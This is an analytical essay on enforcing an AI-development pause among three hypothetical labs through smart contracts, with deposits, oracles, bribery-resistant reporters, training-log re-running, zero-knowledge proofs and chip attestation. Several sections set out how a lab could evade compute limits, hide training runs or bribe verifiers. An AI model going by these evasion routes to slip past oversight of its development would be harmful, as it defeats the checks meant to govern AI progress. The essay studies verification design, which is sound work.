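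Before a program can test "If X, then Y", somebody has to decide what "substantial chance", "reliably fail" and "highly unlikely" mean. A, B and C could replace these phrases with tests. X might become a score above 60 per cent on a set of weapons-related tasks, and one part of Y might become a hired team's failure to extract the advice in 200 hours. The program could then take the deposit if the oracle reported X and no report of Y followed within 30 days. Each company would know whether it was complying, but a team's failure in 200 hours is weak evidence that an attacker would fail in 2,000.

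The test for X can also come too late, because a developer can run it only on a model that already exists. Karnofsky thinks keeping such a commitment would probably mean pausing development at the first warning signs. A contract would need a second, lower score to mark that point. It would also need an end date, because if X took three years to appear, locking up each $25 billion deposit would cost its owner about $7.5 billion.

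### The proposals of 30 November as contract terms

Amodei's outline for legislation includes an if-then rule. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as calling for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless their safety and security improve to match. As an alternative, he considered limiting the computing power that companies use to increase capabilities. According to UA.News, he prefers the capability thresholds and would let a government agency set them. For A, B and C, the compute limit would be easier to write down.

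Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful new model to improve later ones. The wait would have narrow exceptions for safety work, and the agency could extend it. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said even that would stop a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. The concern behind the proposal is that AI already speeds up AI research. WPXI reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its researchers attributed much of the increase to AI itself.

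A program can easily count 60 days, but the companies would have to agree on when the count begins. Developers save intermediate versions of a model during training, and a developer could use one before declaring the training finished. The count should therefore start when any version first passes a set score. That score would also define "significantly more powerful".

The ban on using the model for capabilities research is harder to write as a condition that code can test, because it depends on the user's purpose. An engineer who asks the model to find a bug in training software may want to make the software more secure or to speed up the next model's training, and the request could look identical either way. A contract could instead allow only the accounts of named safety and security staff to use the model during the wait, and an oracle could check the access logs against that rule. The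 rule would block some harmless uses, and the named staff could still pass useful results to their colleagues.

Full compliance might also achieve less than Amodei hopes. In September he wrote that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect was small because researchers kept using the best AI system already in use, which was only slightly worse than the one being held back. These figures come from one model of a process nobody has yet observed, but they give A, B and C a reason to ask what a term would achieve before spending months defining it.

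OpenAI's response to Amodei, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The first threshold would concern whether people can still oversee what the models do. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would verify compliance, or what would follow a breach. If the specification for A, B and C used this proposal, the threshold, evidence and penalty would be blank.

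### Perplexity as a threshold

OpenAI does propose a unit of measurement for its ceilings, to be combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If the tokens that really came next had probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N.

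Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He also published some of OpenAI's results. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A newer model began to resolve open mathematics problems at about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki wants developers to stop at an agreed level until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

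A, B and C might therefore agree to train no model below 0.70. At present, that number would mean something different at each company. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki himself acknowledged that developers use different evaluation datasets and training mixtures. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which outsiders don't have. The score also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief has said the labs' scores are not directly comparable.

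Some of this looks fixable. An evaluator could run all three companies' models on the same text and adjust for the differences in tokens. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* did this for 19 models with public weights. The models' scores were strongly correlated across three collections of text, made up of web pages, code and miscellaneous material. So the choice of text may matter less than it seems, at least if the collection is broad.

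A ceiling would create a new problem, however, because it would reward developers for a bad score. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any token containing a Z. A real attempt to cheat this way would be subtler. The evaluator would have to keep the test text secret so that developers couldn't train a model to do badly on it.

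Pachocki also warns that nobody knows the lowest score a model can reach. As models approach that score, small improvements will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. If A, B and C lowered their limit by 0.02 at a time, each step could permit a larger gain than the last.

### Keeping to the wording while defeating the purpose

A company can get around a limit without falsifying its score by making progress that the score doesn't measure. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining and doesn't reflect most of what developers do afterwards, such as teaching it to reason through a problem step by step. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all the company's progress in that period came from later training and from reasoning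 models. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would not have prevented most of that progress.

Ivanov estimated the size of this gap by separating the effects of perplexity and release date on a combined index of benchmark results. At a fixed perplexity, models gained 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. The ratio is 52 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75. If the same held for the leading private models, a ceiling on perplexity could cut the speed of progress by about half at most. Ivanov doubts that anyone can assume this, and developers under a ceiling would presumably put more effort into the methods it did not cover.

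The compute limit that A, B and C have chosen has similar gaps:

- **Splitting a run.** A trains a model with 6 × 10^26 operations, saves it, and starts a second run of the same size from the saved weights. Neither run breaks the limit, but together they use 1.2 × 10^27.
- **Moving the effort.** B stops pretraining at 9 × 10^26 and then trains the model on reasoning problems for months, arguing that this is a separate activity. Or it spends the computing power on inference, which means running the finished model, and lets the model work for hours on each question.
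- **Using a partner's model.** X, which never joined, trains a model with 5 × 10^27 operations and licenses it to C. C adapts it with a tiny run of its own.

The companies could close the first gap by counting every operation that went into a model's weights, including those from earlier runs. The same rule would cover later training, and it would cover C's licensed model if it also counted operations by outsiders. But the oracle would then need the full history of every model, perhaps including X's. And if A's current model had already used 8 × 10^26 operations, A could use only 2 × 10^26 more on it during the pause, even for training meant to make it safer. An exemption for safety training would help A, but it would also give all three companies a reason to label as much training as possible as safety work.

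Inference is harder to limit, because a cap low enough to prevent B's tactic could also restrict its service to customers. Counting operations also doesn't account for better methods. Zvi quotes a METR employee who, speaking in a personal capacity, thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently.

### Fixed terms or a power to amend

Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the number of operations needed for a given result each year. By the end of the 180 days, a run of 10^27 operations would achieve what took 1.4 × 10^27 at the start. To hold capabilities at the same level, the limit would have to fall to about 7 × 10^26. The companies could write that reduction into the code, but they would have to guess the rate of improvement months ahead.

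Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what should happen in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because there are too many possible situations to list and nobody has thought of some of them. The parties to an ordinary contract can renegotiate, or ask a court what a clause means in circumstances they did not foresee. A smart contract applies the rule in its code, even if a new training method has made that rule pointless.

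One remedy is to let somebody change the terms, as Amodei's agency could by extending the waiting period. OpenAI's movable ceilings would also need a procedure for changing them. But letting somebody change the terms weakens the assurance that led the companies to lock up their money. If any two of the three companies could change the limit, A and B might lower it to 10^26 after C had paid in, which would turn C's ordinary work into a breach. If changes needed all three votes, C could block a sensible correction until the others paid for its consent. Anyone who could change the terms would also become a target for pressure and theft.

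A few restrictions would reduce the danger. A change could apply only to runs that start at least 30 days after it, and a company that voted against it could leave with its deposit after the usual wait for late reports. The companies could also fix the terms for 60 days at a time and renew them if all three still agreed. Such short periods limit the harm from a badly drafted rule, but they also give each company regular chances to leave.

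### Finding terms without revealing a position

The companies must first agree on a limit and how long it will last, and negotiating can be risky. If A offers to accept a limit of 10^27 but no lower, B may infer how large A's next run is, and B keeps that information even if the talks fail. Each company would like to make an offer that depends on what the others are privately willing to accept.

Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique, is a partial solution. It lets several parties calculate a result without revealing their inputs to one another. It works well for checking whether three ranges of numbers overlap, but less well for negotiating what counts as safety research.

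A language model could mediate that kind of negotiation if the companies could be sure that nobody would read what they told it. They might run it in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs code its owner cannot read or alter. The processor can also sign a statement of which code it ran, which is called attestation. The companies would first approve the model and its instructions, and each would then encrypt its position and send it. A might accept any limit of 10^27 operations or higher for up to 180 days. B might accept 5 × 10^26 or higher for up to 240 days, and C might agree to anything that exempted safety research. If A and B could accept the exemption, the model would propose 10^27 operations for 180 days with the exemption. If it found no acceptable terms, it would report only that and delete the inputs. A would not learn whether B's or C's terms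 had prevented an agreement. If only two companies took part, each could infer from a failure that the other's terms were incompatible with its own.

This design is an untested sketch, and a deal reached this way would still need an oracle and a penalty. Language models may favour certain outcomes in ways that are hard to detect. The companies could use a simpler model that is easier to check, or run several models and accept a proposal only if all the models agreed on it. A company could also submit false limits to see what the model proposed, and with repeated attempts it might work out the others' positions. No one has yet shown how to make honesty a company's best strategy when a language model does the reasoning. A company that usually does well in face-to-face bargaining also has little reason to use a neutral machine instead.

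## Getting trustworthy facts about AI training to the contract

Whichever limit the companies choose, the program that holds their deposits acts on signed messages. Company A could therefore lose $25 billion because of a false message, or exceed the limit and keep the money because nobody reported it.

A digital signature shows who sent a message. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) gives the example of a forged MIT certificate. Anyone can upload one to a blockchain, but only MIT can sign with MIT's key, so readers can tell that the forgery did not come from MIT. The signature does not show that the student passed the exams, and if MIT signs a false certificate, the blockchain preserves it just as it would a true one. The oracle problem is that a blockchain can protect a record from later changes but does not verify that the record was true when it was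 added.

Many oracles are committees of computers that fetch the same data and sign the result. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this guarantees authenticity as long as dishonest members make up less than some threshold, such as a third. Authenticity means only that the oracle accurately passes on what a named source published. If the source is a log server that A runs, a committee of 20 honest computers will still pass on any false figure A publishes.

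An outside source would be better. The survey describes oracles that let a borrower prove to a lender that her bank's website shows a credit score above 700, without giving the lender access to her account. A could similarly prove that its cloud provider billed it for fewer than a certain number of chip-hours. But B and C would have to trust the provider, which may own shares in A, and the proof would not cover data centres that A owns.

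### Who could report a breach

For those data centres, somebody has to look at A's records or machines. The companies have several kinds of reporter to choose from.

| Reporter | Who pays | Whom a cheat would have to bribe | How to correct a wrong report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | The company under audit, or all three jointly | One firm, or one employee who holds its key | Appeal to the contract's panel |
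| A panel of experts | All three companies | A majority of the members | Appeal to a second panel or an arbitrator |
| A vote of token holders | The voting system, from fees and penalties | Holders of enough tokens to win | Often no appeal beyond the vote |
| A claim that stands unless someone challenges it | The claimant, who posts a bond, and any challenger | Whoever would otherwise challenge | A challenge sends the claim to a vote or a panel |
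| An embedded evaluator who signs findings | The host company or a joint fund | The evaluator or the evaluator's employer | The panel re-examines the records |

An auditor whom A pays and can replace has a reason to avoid upsetting A. That reason would be weaker if the developers paid the auditor jointly and appointed it for a fixed term. If a panel does the audit, a cheat must win over more people, but each member needs access to A's trade secrets or must rely on a colleague who has it.

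The fourth arrangement takes little work when most claims are true, because nobody has to do anything unless someone challenges a claim. But it needs an outsider who can recognize a false claim. If A claims to have complied, B and C have every reason to challenge the claim but probably have no evidence against it.

Evaluators embedded in an AI company would have the best view of its training. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that a company can host them without coordinating with its competitors. An evaluator with a cryptographic key could report directly to the contract.

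As written, though, the contract returns a company's deposit if the oracle reports nothing, so A could shut its evaluator out on day 60 and still get its deposit back. The companies could instead require the evaluator to sign a statement each week that it still had access and had seen no run above the limit. Two missing statements in a row would count as a report of a breach. This would raise q, the chance that a cheating company loses its deposit. But it would also let an evaluator threaten an honest company by refusing to sign, and a lost signing key could put $25 billion at risk.

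### A disputed bet of $7 million

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, already use oracles to settle bets involving large sums. Polymarket, one of the biggest, relies on a system called UMA. Somebody proposes an outcome and posts a bond. If nobody objects within a set period of two hours to two days, the outcome stands. Otherwise, holders of UMA's digital token vote on it, which takes another two to four days, and those who vote wrongly lose part of their stake. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), only about 1.5 per cent of proposals are disputed.

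In March 2025, one of these disputes ended with the wrong answer. Traders had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. No deal existed, but somebody proposed "yes". *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that somebody else challenged the proposal, but the vote upheld it. *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (Malwa, 2025) reports that the bond for a proposal was $750 and that the market's odds of a deal rose from 9 to 100 per cent between 24 and 25 March. Polymarket admitted that the market had closed too soon, but denied that this was a market failure and gave no refunds.

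Many users suspected manipulation. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, repeated a journalist's claim that one large holder had cast 5 million tokens, a quarter of the votes, through three accounts. If so, that holder still needed others to vote the same way. *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) suggests why they might have: voters who see a large holder backing the wrong answer may be afraid to vote for the right one. It also found that five accounts controlled 45.6 per cent of UMA's votes and that 13 controlled more than 65 per cent, enough to pass a result.

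Other disputes had more to do with wording. In late 2025, traders had bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket's American platform would go live that year. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that the company then opened the platform to a small group of testers, that traders disagreed about whether that counted as going live, and that the question went to a vote. This is the same kind of dispute as whether a trial with 50 customers counts as a release.

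Reporters can also make honest mistakes. In the disputes that Liu and colleagues examined, more than half of the challenges arose because somebody had proposed an outcome before the specified time. UMA has since developed a newer version of its contract, described in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026), that can accept proposals only from an approved list. This makes the system less open, but lets users identify the reporters.

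Voters in the Ukraine dispute could consult news reports. Liu and colleagues' design for a safer vote also assumes that voters can check the outcome from public evidence. In their simulation, at their middle estimate of voters' costs, a reward of $120 or less per dispute was enough for 99 per cent of the markets the system accepted. However large the reward, token holders could not check A's training without access to its data centres, so they could vote only on whom they believed.

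A panel with access would cost far more than $120, but money is probably not the obstacle. If each of 21 reporters spent $2 million examining A's records, the total would be $42 million, while each company gives up $1.6 billion by locking its deposit for 240 days. A reporter could still save $2 million by copying a colleague's answer, which Liu and colleagues' model does not include.

### The price of a majority

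Suppose those 21 reporters decide by majority vote, and each posts a $50 million bond that it loses if it reports falsely. If A cheats, it needs 11 of them to vote "no breach". Each would want slightly more than its $50 million bond, so the bribes would total about $550 million. That is less than 3 per cent of the deposit A would save, since the smallest deposit that deterred cheating in the earlier example was $20.8 billion.

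Liu and colleagues give a rule for how large the bonds must be. If π is the most an attacker can gain from a false result and α is the share of the vote that decides it, then

total bonds ≥ π / α.

Here π is $20.8 billion and α is 11/21, so the bonds must total about $39.7 billion, or $1.9 billion for each reporter. Few auditors could post that much. If capital costs 10 per cent a year, locking up all the bonds for 240 days would cost $2.6 billion, which the companies would have to pay the reporters in some form.

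Using the same reporters for several cases makes the problem worse. If A and C both cheated and bribed the same 11 people, each of those people would collect two bribes but could lose their bond only once. The bonds would have to total about $79 billion to cover both cases. Liu and colleagues' system guards against this by accepting a new case only if the voters' combined stakes are large enough for all the cases they are judging.

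These sums assume that reporters care only about money. A named auditor who took a bribe would also risk prison and their career, and A would have to find 11 willing people without anyone it approached exposing it. If each person A approached had a 10 per cent chance of going public, there would be a 69 per cent chance that at least one of 11 did so. This is a good reason to use a panel of known professionals rather than a vote of anonymous token holders.

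B could also pay the same $550 million bribe to frame A. The false finding would cost A $25 billion and, under the contract's terms, end the pause for everyone. Weak bonds therefore increase the risk to honest companies as well as the reward for cheating.

### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

In theory, A might not have to pay even $550 million. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe, devised by Andrew Miller, that the attacker pays only if the attack fails. The bribe works against votes in which the majority's answer counts as the truth.

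Suppose each reporter earns a $1 million fee for voting with the majority and loses the $50 million bond for voting against it. A has cheated, and promises $52 million to every reporter who votes "no breach", but will pay only if the majority votes "breach". The table shows what one reporter gains or loses, in millions of dollars.

| | Most others vote "breach" | Most others vote "no breach" |
|---|---|---|
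| Vote "breach" | 1 | −50 |
| Vote "no breach" | 52 − 50 = 2 | 1 |

Voting "no breach" pays more in both columns, so a reporter who cares only about money will vote that way whatever the others do. If all 21 do this, "no breach" wins and A owes nothing. A only has to convince the reporters that it could pay. If the attack fails, at most ten reporters will have voted "no breach", so A would need to set aside no more than $520 million for the few days of the vote.

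Without bonds, a promise of slightly more than the $1 million fee would be enough. Buterin notes that bonds increase what the attacker must promise but don't stop the attack. Reporters don't need to trust A either, because a smart contract can hold the $520 million and pay it out automatically. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) built and tested three similar bribery contracts, aimed at the people whose computers keep the Ethereum blockchain running.

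Buterin concedes that Bitcoin has the same flaw but has survived, perhaps because enough participants are honest for reasons other than money. A public offer to pay for votes in A's favour would also look like a confession, although A could try to hide its identity by using an anonymous account.

A more reliable defence is to let someone other than the majority decide which votes were false. A reporter who joined a false majority could then lose the $50 million bond, and A's promise would not cover the loss. A would have to pay the 11 reporters whatever the outcome, which brings the cost back to $550 million. Liu and colleagues propose a system of this type, in which voters settle ordinary disputes, anyone who posts a bond can appeal to a trusted reviewer, and the reviewer can take the stakes of those who voted falsely.

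In Liu and colleagues' system, the review comes after the payout and does not reverse it. A, B and C would want the review to finish before the program returned a deposit, because $550 million in forfeited bonds would hardly compensate B and C if A had already withdrawn $25 billion. The system's guarantee also assumes that somebody appeals every manipulated vote and that the reviewer always rules correctly. So the three companies still have to trust the final reviewer for reasons other than that reviewer's bond.

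### Proving compliance or punishing breaches

All of these reporters look for breaches so that the contract can punish them. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) call this approach optimistic and contrast it with requiring cryptographic proof that a party has kept its commitment. They observed that most systems in use were optimistic because proofs were complex and expensive.

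They argue that penalties fall short when payoffs have a fat tail, meaning that a rare outcome is enormously valuable. For example, suppose cheating is usually worth $10 billion to A, but in one case out of a hundred A's researchers discover a method that makes going first worth $1 trillion. The average gain is then $19.9 billion, and with q = 0.5 and f = 0.02 a deposit of $41.5 billion would be enough to offset it. But A will know whether it has found the method before it decides whether to cheat, and if it has, only a deposit of about $2.1 trillion would stop it. The smaller deposit would therefore deter cheating in the 99 ordinary cases but not in the one that matters most. Sun and colleagues mention a $20 million loss that somebody caused by exploiting lopsided payoffs in a commitment on a blockchain.

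Proofs solve this problem for transactions on a blockchain, because the computers that keep the ledger can reject any transaction that lacks a valid proof. In A's data centre, nothing can block a forbidden run in this way unless the chips themselves do. For A, B and C, then, proofs would mainly help by bringing q close to 1 and f close to 0. With perfect evidence, the deposit could fall from $20.8 billion to about $10 billion in the ordinary case, but a gain of $1 trillion would still require a deposit of $1 trillion.

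Sun and colleagues also warn about the apparently easier solution of having a mediator inspect each party's private records and vouch for them. The mediator can take bribes at little risk, since no single participant can prove that it lied. An embedded evaluator would be in a similar position unless A's records let a second evaluator repeat the check.

### Logs that somebody can check again

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to keep such records in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Adapted to the agreement among A, B and C, it could work like this:

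1. Before a run, A records its code, its settings and the model's random starting weights. It computes a hash of these files, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the files changes, and publishes the hash on the blockchain.
2. Every few hours, A saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that moment. It publishes a hash of the checkpoint and of the data used since the previous one.
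3. After the run, an inspector picks some of the intervals between checkpoints. A sends the files for those intervals to a data centre that all three companies trust.
4. The data centre confirms that the files match the published hashes, repeats the training for each chosen interval, and compares the result with A's next checkpoint.

The hashes reveal nothing useful about the model, but they prevent A from making up a different training history once it knows which intervals the inspector wants to check. Re-running those intervals then tests whether the history is true. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that partial re-running can confirm almost any property of a run, because the trusted data centre receives the run's full record.

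If a run has 1,000 intervals and A has falsified 50 of them, repeating 60 at random will expose at least one false interval about 95 per cent of the time, using 6 per cent of the run's computation. But A may need to falsify only one interval. It could secretly use 1.2 × 10^27 operations to train the model and present all that progress as the result of a single afternoon. Sixty random checks would find that interval only 6 per cent of the time, so the inspector should also repeat the intervals in which the model improved most.

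Another test checks whether a model has memorized its most recent training data, as models tend to do. If a checkpoint does no better on the data A says it was just trained on than on other data, the record is probably false. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists such memorization tests alongside re-running.

Even if A is honest, repeating a training run may not give exactly the same results. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, and the small differences grow over many steps. The inspector has to allow some tolerance, which a cheat could exploit, or A has to use software that makes the results repeatable.

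### Proofs that keep the model secret

Re-running exposes A's data and weights to the trusted data centre. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this because it shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it.

Someone can check a calculation without repeating it. Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. If A claims that the product of two matrices is a third, a checker can choose a random list of numbers, multiply it by the third matrix, and then separately multiply it by the first two in turn. The results will match if the claim is true and will almost certainly differ if it is false. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes far less work than multiplying two matrices. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate versions of this check on numbers that A keeps hidden but has fixed with a cryptographic commitment.

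Checking such a proof takes little time. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a laptop verified one step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) in about 8 milliseconds. Producing the proof took 17 to 31 seconds. Producing it is slow because the proof must account for every intermediate number in the computation, and because AI chips are not built for the kind of arithmetic it uses.

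In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that proving inference took 10 to 20 times as long as the inference itself for models the size of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Researchers have since proved computations on much larger models. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, and Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, give these figures:

| What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce it |
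|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | Just under 15 minutes |
| One fine-tuning step that changes only a small add-on | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes |
| One full training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| A finished model's score on 512 tokens, main operations only | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

The projects used different hardware and methods, so their times are not directly comparable. Xia and colleagues also list a company's claim that it can prove the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second. No outside researchers have reviewed this claim, but if it is right, proofs of inference may soon be practical for some uses.

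Proofs of training are much further off. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as much computation as the step itself. At that rate, a 100-day run would need 100,000 days of proving on similar hardware, or about 274 years. A frontier model would probably take even longer, because updating all the weights is harder to prove than updating a small add-on. Proving one randomly chosen step in a thousand would take about as much computation as the whole run, and would again be likely to miss a single falsified step. Liang and colleagues conclude that proving every step of a large language model's training is impractical with current techniques.

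They suggest that the developer instead prove the finished model's score on a test. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test, so the developer can't adjust the model to it. The proof can cover average prediction error, from which anyone can calculate perplexity, so it would suit a limit like the one OpenAI's Pachocki proposed. An evaluator could check the score without seeing the weights.

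Such a proof does not show how many operations A used, so it would not help with the 10^27 limit. It also does not show that the model A committed to is its best one. A could submit an older model, or one it had trained to do badly on ordinary text.

### Chips that sign what they ran

A trusted execution environment can produce a signed record of the code it ran, called an attestation. Attestation adds little to the cost of training, but B and C have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the chip's design, and attackers have broken protected hardware before.

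In the agreement among A, B and C, the signed statements would record how the chips were used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that data centres produce a signed certificate for each workload, stating how much computation it used. If the inspector knows the total capacity of A's chips, A has to produce certificates for nearly all of that capacity or explain what the chips were doing.

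Suppose A has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 useful operations a second. Over 180 days they can provide 432 million chip-hours, or about 1.6 × 10^27 operations. If A's certificates cover 300 million chip-hours, the remaining 132 million could have supplied at most 4.8 × 10^26 operations, less than half the limit. The certificates therefore don't have to account for every hour to rule out a separate, hidden run over the limit on those chips.

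The inspector still has to check that the certified workloads are not pieces of one large run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the monitoring software can't treat whatever leaves a cluster at the end as the trained model, because a developer could disguise weights as ordinary output.

Chips could also store evidence by occasionally saving a hash of the weights in their memory. Shavit's scheme relies on such snapshots, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that they were one to five years away. An inspector would then need to examine very few chips. A run of 10^27 operations over 180 days would occupy about 64,000 of the chips in the example. If A owned 500,000 and every chip in the run had saved a snapshot, a random sample of 34 would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one with a snapshot from the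 run.

### Runs that nobody declares

The sample works only if the inspector has a complete list of A's chips. If A rents another 64,000 through a company that B and C have never heard of, none of the 34 chips the inspector draws will be among them. The time sheets will still balance, because neither the hidden chips nor their hours will appear in the total.

Better cryptography would not reveal undeclared training runs, because each proof covers only a run that somebody has chosen to declare. The promise among A, B and C covers every run that any of them starts in 180 days, but A could prove beyond doubt that one run used 8 × 10^26 operations while a second run of 2 × 10^27 went on elsewhere. Shavit's scheme therefore includes tracking who owns advanced chips, so that nobody can build up a large unknown stock. The contract could pay people to search for hidden data centres, but it would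 have to rely on what they found.

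## Choosing what the contract can take away or lock

A smart contract controls only what its code can transfer, normally tokens on the same blockchain. If a tip about a hidden data centre led the oracle to report A, the contract could move A's deposit, but it could not cut the power to the data centre or delete a model. To put more than these tokens at stake, the companies need people or machines outside the blockchain that will act on what the contract records.

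| What a company puts at stake | What happens after a breach | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The program sends the deposit to a fund | A gain from cheating that exceeds the expected loss |
| Model weights | Custodians withhold or release a decryption key | A second copy of the weights |
| Use of AI chips | Signers stop issuing the licences that the chips need | Chips that run without a licence |

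### Which money to lock

The simplest deposit would be a cryptocurrency such as ether, which people use to pay fees on the Ethereum blockchain. No company issues ether, so no company can freeze it. But its price swings widely, and ether lost about two thirds of its value in 2022. If A locked $25 billion of ether and the price fell by a third, the deposit would be worth $16.7 billion, less than the $20.8 billion that deterred cheating in the earlier example. A could buy a hedge that pays out when ether falls, but the payout would go to A outside the contract, so A would still have less to lose by cheating.

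A would have to start with a deposit of about $62 billion for it to stay above $20.8 billion after losing two thirds of its value. The contract could instead require A to top up its deposit within a week of a fall, and treat failure to do so as a breach. The contract would then need a second oracle to report the price, and A might have to find billions of dollars while markets were falling.

A dollar-backed token, or stablecoin, avoids most of this. Its issuer holds cash or short-term government debt and promises to exchange each token for one dollar. The issuer's ability to keep that promise depends on its reserves. USDC, a large dollar-backed token, briefly fell below 90 cents in March 2023 after its issuer, Circle, disclosed that it had $3.3 billion in the failed Silicon Valley Bank.

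The issuer can usually freeze tokens too, as Circle did in 2022 at addresses under US sanctions. If a court ordered a freeze on the contract's address, the program could neither return B's deposit nor send A's to the fund. A might seek such an order as soon as the oracle reported it for a violation, which would lower q. The companies could split each deposit equally among tokens from three issuers, but a company would then have to lock $31.2 billion to have $20.8 billion left if one issuer froze its share.

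Whether a developer could lock that much depends on its spare cash, and revenue is a poor guide to that. A company with no savings that takes in $60 billion a year and spends $70 billion on chips, electricity and staff would have to raise the deposit from lenders or investors. Outsiders can check how much cash Anthropic held because its October prospectus had to include audited accounts, but privately held developers don't have to publish their accounts.

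Some tokens represent shares in a money-market fund and pass interest on to their holder. At 4 per cent a year, that interest would cut the cost of locking $25 billion for 240 days from about $1.6 billion to $1 billion. A could also offer new shares in itself, which would require no cash. If A were worth $500 billion, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $25 billion. But a share is an entry in a register kept by the company or its agent, so even if the program transferred a token representing the shares, A's registrar would still have to recognize the new owner.

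### Who should receive a forfeited deposit

If B and C shared A's $25 billion, each would receive $12.5 billion from a finding against A. Bribing a majority of the 21 reporters in the earlier example would cost about $550 million. A false finding would also end the pause, which was worth $10 billion to B in the first payoff table, but B would still come out almost $2 billion ahead.

The program could destroy the deposit by sending the tokens to an address for which nobody has the key. This would remove B's reward, but B and C would get no compensation for having waited while A went ahead. And if the deposit consisted of dollar-backed tokens, the issuer would profit from the finding, because it would keep $25 billion in reserves that nobody could claim.

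A forfeited bond could also go to people who were harmed, as *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes. People affected by an AI agent contribute a special currency for or against letting it run, and its operator posts a bond. If a review finds that the agent caused harm, the objectors who suffered it share the bond in proportion to their harm, regardless of how much they contributed. The finding can be challenged and appealed, because somebody still has to judge who was harmed and by how much.

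If A breached the pause, B and C would be harmed, but they would also gain from a false accusation against A. The contract could limit their compensation to $1.6 billion each, roughly what it costs them to lock their own deposits, and give the rest to the fund. For most of the 180 days, B would then lose more from the pause ending than it would collect. Near the end of the 180 days, B would have little left to lose, so the compensation should shrink over time.

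The choice of fund matters for the same reason. If the fund paid for AI safety research, an evaluator who hoped for a grant would benefit from finding a breach. The fund's likely beneficiaries should therefore not report or judge breaches.

### Holding model weights in escrow

A developer's most valuable digital asset may be the weights of its best model. The companies can't store them in the contract, because the files are huge and anyone can read what is on a public blockchain. Company A could instead encrypt the weights and hand over the decryption key. That key can't go on the blockchain either, so custodians would have to hold it and act on what the contract records.

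Secret sharing splits a key so that no custodian can use it alone. Suppose the key is 7. A chooses a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives three custodians the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One custodian alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. They can also require three or more custodians to cooperate by using curves instead of lines.

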